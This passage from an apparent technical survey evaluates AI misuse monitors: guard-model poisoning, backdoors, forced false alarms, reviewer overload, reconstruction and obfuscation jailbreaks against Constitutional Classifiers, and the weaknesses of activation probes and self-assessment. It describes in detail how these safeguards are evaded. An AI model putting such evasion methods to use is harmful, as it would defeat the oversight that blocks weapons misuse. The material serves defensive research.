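In the "meeting" example, spammers had to alter about a fifth of all spam. Newer monitors may fail after much less tampering. In a method called rapid response, a developer collects jailbreaks that got through, has a language model write variants of them, and trains the guard model on the results. Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards use this method. The variants let the developer learn from only a few examples, but they also increase the influence of anyone who plants some of those examples. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, 18 planted examples were enough to poison 1% of a training set of 6,000.

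The attacker in this experiment could alter only jailbreaks, not harmless examples or labels, and could still cause both false positives and false negatives. One attack made the guard model flag 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five targeted subjects, the model flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% in other subjects. An operator who watches only the overall false-positive rate could easily miss this.

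Another attack taught the guard model to treat a chosen topic as a sign of safety. Up to 96% of harmful requests that mentioned the topic then got through. The guard model still reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of each type of jailbreak, so a routine accuracy check probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. These results come from Llama Guard 4, an openly available model, and a company's private pipeline may have further checks.

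Large training sets offer limited protection against poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, while 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is very different from making a monitor miss weapons requests. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests, and developers often build guard models by fine-tuning.

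*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can filter the data before training, limit the influence of suspicious examples during training, or inspect the finished model. When Huang and colleagues had a language model screen incoming jailbreaks, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 poisoned examples to get 18 through. Limiting how many examples come from any one account would make this harder.

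Using SecAlign to write the variants cut false positives on law questions from 98% to 0%. However, this blocks only one method of attack, since adding poisoned examples directly to the training set also worked. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors either. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor, but *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites earlier research in which backdoors survived safety training.

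### Forced false alarms

An attacker can cause false alarms without altering the training data. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* examines a scenario in which an attacker slightly alters ordinary pictures, such as landscapes or pets, and posts them online. When other people use these pictures in legitimate requests to an AI service, its guard model blocks the requests.

The researchers tested four guard models that read both images and text, with white-box access to each. Their summary reports that 78–84% of the altered images triggered a false alarm, even though the attacker didn't know what text users would send with them. Individual results ranged from 70% to 86%. The guard models almost never flagged the original images. The attacker could also choose which offence the models flagged, such as violence, with 77–81% success. That could have serious consequences where flags lead to bans.

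An attacker can trigger false alarms as a denial-of-service attack, so that legitimate users can't get their requests answered even though the service is running normally. False alarms can also overwhelm reviewers. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 flags a day and the monitor raises about that many, 90 of them correct. If an attacker adds 40,000 false flags and the reviewers read a random selection, they will see only about 18 of the 90. This puts pressure on the operator to hire more reviewers, raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. The last two restore service immediately but let more harm through, so an attacker could use false alarms to prepare for real misuse.

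Keeping the guard model's weights private helps a great deal. Images made to fool one of the four models fooled the others less than 4% of the time, probably because the models process images differently. Simple image processing helped less, and the attack still worked 61% of the time against the best of three methods. An operator could also have a second, independently built guard model confirm each flag before blocking a request. This would stop most of these false alarms unless the attacker had both models' weights. But if each model catches 90% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, the pair will block only 81%.

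### Overloaded and deferential reviewers

Human reviewers can correct a monitor only if they pay attention and are willing to disagree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence from aviation and other monitoring tasks that this bias leads people to miss problems a system doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. False alarms can cause the opposite problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that they often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

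Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

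Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. People approving an agent's commands also have a different job from trained safety reviewers. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling that sending more cases to reviewers can make a system less safe, because reviewers get tired. The Claude Code figures show how this could happen. Suppose there are ten dangerous cases, and a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous cases among the first 50 they see and 5% after that. If a monitor escalates 50 cases that include eight of the ten, the reviewer catches 1.4 on average. If it escalates 500 cases that include all ten, spread evenly, the reviewer catches about 0.6.

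Reviewers also disagree about what counts as dangerous. When people labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers who mostly approve automated decisions may over time lose the skills to challenge them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

The most direct fix is to send people fewer cases and choose them better. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* also found that reviewers over-rely on the AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer unless they can check it easily. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes logging the cases that the system handled without a person and regularly sending people a sample to review.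 A sample that includes unflagged cases can reveal misses that would never appear in the ordinary queue. However, harm is rare, so a small random sample will usually contain none.

The table lists who can exploit each weakness, the errors it causes and the main repairs.

| Weakness | Who can exploit it | Error produced | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context or understanding | Users, third parties who plant text, the monitored model | Misses | Show the relevant context, judge actions, use a more capable monitor |
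| Instructions in the judged text | Anyone whose text the monitor reads | Misses or false alarms | Mark off the material, train the monitor to ignore instructions in it |
| Harm split across requests | Users, especially those with several accounts | Misses and late flags | Keep a record for each user, link accounts |
| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text enters the training set | Misses or false alarms | Screen new examples, limit each account's share, test by topic |
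| Forced false alarms | Attackers with the monitor's weights | False alarms, then misses if the operator loosens the monitor | Keep weights private, confirm flags with a second monitor |
| Overloaded or deferential reviewers | Anyone who can generate many flags; also occurs without an attacker | Misses and wrongly upheld flags | Escalate fewer cases, have reviewers decide first, sample unflagged cases |

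## How well do classifiers that read prompts and replies hold up?

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers and paid outsiders to attack both. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They held up much better than the academic defences that Carlini and others broke. Attackers typically needed tens of hours to find a jailbreak that worked on most of a set of dangerous questions. Still, people found universal jailbreaks for several versions, and by October 2026 an automated system could match the best human attackers within two days.

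### Training a classifier from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining school chemistry. The allowed categories keep the classifier from treating any mention of chemistry as a threat.

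The researchers then generate the training examples with a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of them. The helpful-only model writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to each, and another model filters out accidental refusals. To add variety, the researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model devise new attacks. They also include harmless questions from contractors.

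This lets the developer respond quickly to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new data. But the classifier learns from attacks that a language model generated, and a real attacker may come up with something else.

The original system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt. The output classifier read the reply as the model wrote it and, at every token, estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate went above a threshold, the system stopped the reply at that point.

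### What the first attackers achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000 hours". Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got more than six with a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's.

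But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The figures usually quoted with the 3,000 hours, a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals and 23.7% more computing, come from a later version, so no single system had achieved all of the headline results. The refusal figure is also imprecise. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant.

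The researchers tested the later version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The test was static, so the attacks couldn't change in response to the classifiers the way a human attacker's would.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, anyone could spend a week trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

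Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real deployment. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and retrain. Both points are fair, but the participants had a week and were competing for a $20,000 prize, and a serious weapons programme could spend far more time and money.

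### Why judging prompts and replies separately left gaps

Anthropic's later tests exposed two weaknesses in this design. Cunningham and colleagues call one of them reconstruction. An attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through innocent material, such as a long block of code, so the input classifier never reads the question in one place. The model then puts the pieces back together.

The other weakness is output obfuscation, in which the model answers in coded language, such as harmless names for dangerous chemicals. Some of these replies make no sense without the prompt that set up the code, and the output classifier did not receive that prompt. An attacker could combine the two methods so that neither classifier had enough information to detect the harm.

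The exchange classifier closes much of this gap by checking the prompt, then checking the reply alongside the prompt as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues ran an input classifier on the whole exchange, so they didn't need to train a new model. It often caught reconstruction attacks once the model began to reply, because the reassembled text tended to resemble the ciphers that input classifiers already learn to block.

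Attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often with the new classifier as with the old pair. But it cost 50% more to run, because a fairly large model now had to read every reply.

### Cutting the cost with a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small one cost about a third as much per exchange and passed on around 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs about

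1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. Making the second stage cheaper would therefore save little, while a nearly free first stage would remove most of the cost.

The full system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. The new version of the large classifier, which was better engineered and built on a more recent model, already cost three times less by itself.

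### Replacing the first stage with a probe

A linear probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

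The difficulty is getting a useful score at every token. The basic probe score at token t is

z(t) = w·h(t) + b

where h(t) now joins the activations from all the layers into one long list. A single odd word can push this score up and stop a harmless reply. To prevent that, the researchers average the scores of the last 16 tokens during training:

m(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + ... + z(t−15)] / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 6, the average is −1.5, which the probe still treats as harmless. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1, and the probe leans towards harmful. When the probe is in use, the researchers replace this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the computer then has to store only one number.

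Each label applies to a whole exchange, which causes a problem that averaging doesn't fix. Two replies might start with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. If training treats every token equally, the shared paragraph counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% probability of being harmful.

The researchers' solution is a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and here it depends mostly on the tokens with the highest scores:

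weight(t) = exp(m(t)/T) / sum over all tokens s of exp(m(s)/T)

loss = sum over all tokens t of weight(t) × error(t)

With p(t) = sigmoid(m(t)), the error is −log p(t) for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p(t)) for a harmless one. The temperature T controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1. A very high T would weight all tokens equally.

The table compares the loss with equal weights and with softmax weights for an example exchange with just three averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3.

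| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

The probe now receives almost no penalty for giving the innocent opening of a harmful exchange a low score, since it caught the harmful part. In a harmless exchange, the penalty for its one confident mistake is nearly three times as large. That suits a monitor that checks a reply as it is generated, because one false alarm is enough to cut the reply off.

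Averaging and weighting each lowered the success rate of attacks, and combining them lowered it most. The probe that used both missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It outperformed the small classifier from the cascade and almost matched the large one, although it flagged more harmless science questions. The red-teamers were not trying to fool this probe, so attackers who were would probably succeed more often.

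### Combining the probe and the classifier

The probe and the large classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. This makes a combination worthwhile. In the final system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The system then decides using

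final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If a disguise lowers the classifier's score for an exchange to −1 but the probe scores the exchange at 2, the final score is still 0.65. As in any cascade, though, combining the scores can't help with an exchange that the first stage never escalates.

The researchers chose the best weights for each pair of monitors using the same attacks they reported results on, which usually makes results look a little better than they are. This probably matters little here, since equal weights did almost as well when pairing the probe with the large classifier.

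### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each of the four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to get answers this detailed to all eight questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Vulnerabilities found and queries sent | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme | Production traffic refused |
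|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. If the old system added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final system, at 3.5% of that, would add a little under 1%. This agrees with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for serving Claude Opus 4.

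The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the old design in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their own tests. Anthropic reports a larger drop, 87%, because it compares the final system with the 2025 version, which refused 0.38%. The final system refused more traffic than the cascade before it.

Counts of one, two and five are too low to show much about which of the last three systems is hardest to break. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old ones with their marking schemes for practice. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which counts in favour of the later systems. The systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the model matters much less than the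 classifiers.

The time attackers needed is perhaps more informative. The four universal jailbreaks against the old system took an average of 27 hours each, according to the people who found them, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. In 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, people found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A casual user is unlikely to spend that long, but a committed group easily could.

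### Attackers outside the bounty programme

The table's zero for the two-stage cascade is misleading on its own. Bounty hunters sent more than half a million queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. So even a large bounty programme can miss what the best attackers could do, and the final system's zero comes from the same kind of programme.

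Automation has since made this kind of search much faster. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties on three generations of the biological-weapons classifiers it uses in production. It then ran an automated red-teaming system against the same classifiers, using the same eight questions. According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question and matched it on the other. The automated system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

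This comparison shows that hours of human effort are a poor measure of security, since an unskilled person may soon be able to break in one overnight run a classifier that takes a skilled person 30 hours. It doesn't show that the automated system found a universal jailbreak, because the best attack may have been different for each question. Anthropic can use the same system to find and repair weaknesses before release, and it has an advantage over outsiders, who risk losing their accounts if they send thousands of suspicious prompts. Whether that advantage is enough depends on how quickly the company notices and bans those accounts.

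Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers. Government institutes in the United States and Britain and the research group FAR.AI have also red-teamed versions of them, but the numbers in the table are from Anthropic's own programme. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a blog post by researchers who tested other misuse detectors, says they had no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems and recommends studying those systems much more thoroughly.

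### Classifiers for other kinds of harm

The red-teaming results cover only weapons of mass destruction. Classifiers suit this field fairly well because most users never ask about it and experts can list much of the dangerous information in advance. There is less evidence from other fields.

Anthropic reports that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of harmful examples in a preliminary test, with no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The examples were synthetic, and nobody was trying to evade the classifier. If every error was a miss, those percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the test examples were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. Finding no false positives is also weak evidence of a low false positive rate unless the test is large. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless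 examples with no false positives.

For cyberattacks, the public figure is more impressive but even narrower, because it covers a single jailbreak technique. In mid-2026 the US government imposed export controls after someone found a way to jailbreak Claude Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic brought the model back in July with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against a technique nobody had tried yet.

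Broader coverage has also meant more false alarms. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system can hand it to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" at first triggered this switch. Anthropic later fixed that case.

Safeguards can also lower performance on ordinary programming work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. Anthropic attributed the difference to its cybersecurity safeguards, although none of the benchmark's tasks involve cyberattacks. This kind of loss affects the minority of users whose legitimate work resembles an attack, so a refusal rate measured on all traffic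 can hide it.

### When the classifier works but the system around it fails

Even an accurate classifier can't block a reply unless the software acts on its flags. During the first bounty programme, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. This made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak, although the classifier had flagged the replies. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red-teamers should attack the deployed system as well as the classifier.

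In a larger failure of this kind, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could review what the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high-risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

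That is a small number, and some of the remaining 440 may have been legitimate testing. But Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. That person would not have needed the jailbreaks that took bounty hunters 30 or 100 hours to find.

### Can a model judge its own conversation?

Anthropic's newest monitor uses Claude itself instead of a separate classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see the instruction or the assessment.

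Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate calculations are still in memory. The model only has to process a short instruction and write a few tokens, while a separate monitor would have to read everything from the beginning. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

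At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the stronger classifier labelled high priority. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so a harmful conversation disguised well enough to fool both doesn't count as a miss. The conversations presumably include some in which Claude recognised a harmful request and refused it, and these should be the easiest to flag.

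A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward assessments that had the right format, identified and categorised the harm correctly, and gave a priority close to the one Mythos Preview gave. A model trained this way may well miss the same harms that Mythos Preview misses.

Even so, the method seems to generalise well. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, detection of the omitted harm barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to over 90%. The method also depends heavily on the model's ability. Across four model sizes, detection at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, so a developer with only small models would get little from self-assessment.

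The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the model an attack has just fooled also has to detect the attack. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a small external classifier may understand less, but it is isolated from whatever got the main model to cooperate.

How serious this is depends on how the attack worked. If the model accepts a user's false claim to be a licensed researcher, its assessment will probably rest on the same claim, but an external monitor reading the conversation might accept it too. In other cases, the model may help with a request that it could recognise as harmful if asked. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* finds that leading models often lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that they may answer requests they would themselves label harmful. Asking the model directly afterwards could work very well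 in these cases. The hardest case is an attack that keeps influencing the model, such as an adopted persona or planted text that tells it how to answer later questions. The attack is still in the conversation when the model makes its assessment, and only an external monitor has a chance of reading it without having already followed it.

In one Anthropic test, using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, Phoenix reports. About two thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. This is a poor result for a monitor that catches 94% of high-priority cases on ordinary traffic. The likely explanation, according to the article, is that attackers could see which messages the system blocked and try again. But some of the attacks may have succeeded because the model was still under their influence. A test in which the attackers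 got no feedback would help separate the two explanations.

Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background and groups the flags by customer each night. Accounts with several serious flags in a day go to its safety team. This makes the 1% false-positive rate much less of a problem. If an innocent customer has 20 conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%. Someone who has ten harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of a flag, will almost certainly get at least three. In practice, the flags won't be independent. A security researcher may get false flags all day because their work looks suspicious. An attacker may also avoid every flag by reusing one reliable disguise.

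The method has already caught misuse that Anthropic's other monitors missed. In one case, a customer accounted for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, the method led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Neither case shows that the method works against people who know about it and adapt, but many criminals probably don't try hard to hide from a monitor they can't see.

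End-of-day detection of misuse works best when the harm takes many conversations, as a large scam does. It helps much less against someone who needs only a few dangerous answers about a weapon, who will have them before anyone reads the flag. Anthropic describes self-assessment as an additional layer, and O'Shei likewise expects companies to keep fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't override.

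## How well do monitors that read a model's internal activity hold up?

A probe reads a model's activations, whereas self-assessment asks the model to judge a conversation in words. In the most detailed public test, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that were nearly as good as a full language model at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But their preferred probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them. They also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

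### Why a probe might be harder to fool

Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the protected model has already computed. They may also be harder to fool than text classifiers. A disguised request is only useful to an attacker if the protected model can interpret it correctly, in which case the model's activations should reflect the real request, even when a guard model fails to detect it from the text. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher. Attackers also can't set the activations directly, and usually can't see the probe's score.

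This only helps if the probe has learned how the model represents harm. If it has instead learned some other pattern that happened to separate harmful from harmless examples in its training data, it can fail when the data change.

### Testing on prompts unlike the training data

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash using activations from a layer halfway through the model. The probes read users' prompts but not the model's replies. The researchers chose cyberattacks because harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble legitimate ones from security staff and programmers.

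The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, single prompts. They deliberately made the validation and test sets different. The ordinary harmless prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. In the test set, these ordinary prompts were all coding prompts, a type the validation set left out. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on the validation set, so they couldn't tune it to the test set.

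Long prompts appeared only in the test set. The researchers made them by combining a request with whole codebases, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts this long is possible, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

### Finding a short harmful passage in a long prompt

Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. An attention probe tries to fix this by learning which tokens should count most:

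score = sum over j of exp(q·y(j)) × v·y(j) / sum over j of exp(q·y(j))

Here y(j) is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it. The learned list of numbers v gives each token a score, and the learned list q determines how much weight that score gets. Attention probes usually have several pairs of v and q, called heads, and add up their results.

This works until the harmless tokens outnumber the harmful ones by so much that their combined weight wins anyway. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe avoids the problem by taking the highest-scoring token for each head, however long the prompt is:

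score = sum over heads of the maximum, over tokens j, of v·y(j)

As a compromise, their rolling-window probe calculates an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest one.

The table shows how the four designs behave in a made-up example with one head. Ordinary tokens score −1 and have a weight of 1, while harmful tokens score 8 and have a weight of 55. The harmless prompt contains one token that scores 8 but has a weight of 1. A total above 0 counts as harmful.

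| Prompt | Average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful tokens together in 1,000 | −0.9 | 2.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 harmful tokens together in 100,000 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 stray token in 100,000 harmless ones | −1.0 | −1.0 | 8 | −0.1 |

Attention catches the harmful passage in the short prompt but misses it in the long one. MultiMax catches it in both but also raises a false alarm over the stray token. The rolling window classifies all three cases correctly, though it would also raise a false alarm if the stray token had a weight of 55.

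False alarms are a particular danger for MultiMax because longer prompts give it more chances to make a mistake. If one harmless token in 10 million gets a very high score, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 9% for a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

### What the probes caught and missed

The results broadly follow this pattern. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts using written instructions.

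| Test set | Average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False-positive rate** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
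| **Miss rate** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed 87.9% of the long attacks. False alarms came instead from MultiMax designs, and one with 20 heads flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. These results contradict the researchers' statement that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

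The researchers chose the rolling-window probe for further work because it did reasonably well across their tests. Its combined error score, which counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses, was 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the averaging probe and 2.04% for Flash. An attention probe trained on long prompts scored 2.38%, so the better design achieved most of the benefit of that more demanding training.

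AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best had an error of 2.53% and used the same basic idea as MultiMax, which the search found independently. Its error was not statistically significantly different from that of the rolling-window probe. But design matters much more than luck in training, since choosing the best of 100 random starting points typically lowered the error by only 0.3 points.

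Some of the other probes missed far fewer disguised attacks but flagged far more of everything. One missed only 3.9% of the automated red-teaming set but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations. When the researchers set the threshold with a fifth as much weight on misses, the rolling-window probe's false-positive rate on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its miss rate on the red-teaming set rose from 42% to 70%. Even 0.2% is four times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged, and a probe held to that rate by itself would probably miss still more attacks.

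### Letting a language model decide the close cases

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave the lowest error, lower than either monitor's alone. Sending more made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme.

The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably doesn't describe the same setting as the 8% figure, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if all prompts cost the same. An appendix puts the share sent to Flash at about 3%, which fits the lower cost better. The error bars are wide enough that the cascade's lead over Flash is uncertain, but the cascade is much cheaper by any of these figures.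 The findings have informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

### Ordinary typing errors

A probe can also fail when nobody is attacking it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts given to Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Their examples came from 29 public datasets, and the probe read the activations only at the end of the user's message. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 97.4% of malicious prompts. When the researchers added about three common slips to each message, such as a mistyped letter or wrong punctuation, detection fell to 85.4%. The AUC barely fell, from 0.998 to 0.9925, so a developer who looked only at that figure could miss the problem.

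The cause is mostly local. In three different models, a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by an average of 43° to 56°, while its length stayed about the same. Rotating an activation of length R by an angle θ moves it a distance of

2R × sin(θ/2)

A 50° rotation therefore moves it by 85% of its own length, compared with 9% for a 5° rotation, and can easily change a linear probe's score. The disturbance faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so typos do the most damage just before the point where the probe reads.

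That suggests a simple repair, having the probe read the model's activity a little later. David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the user's message and put the probe at the end of that text. They did this in a separate branch of the computation that doesn't affect the model's reply. The loss in detection shrank from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training the probe on mistyped messages instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

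Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a point to the same slips. But when every second word contained a typo, attention and MultiMax probes lost about 3.8 points, and a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8.

Unfamiliar data caused a bigger problem than typing errors. When David and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested the probes on it without adding any typos, the average AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design.

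### Rounding errors

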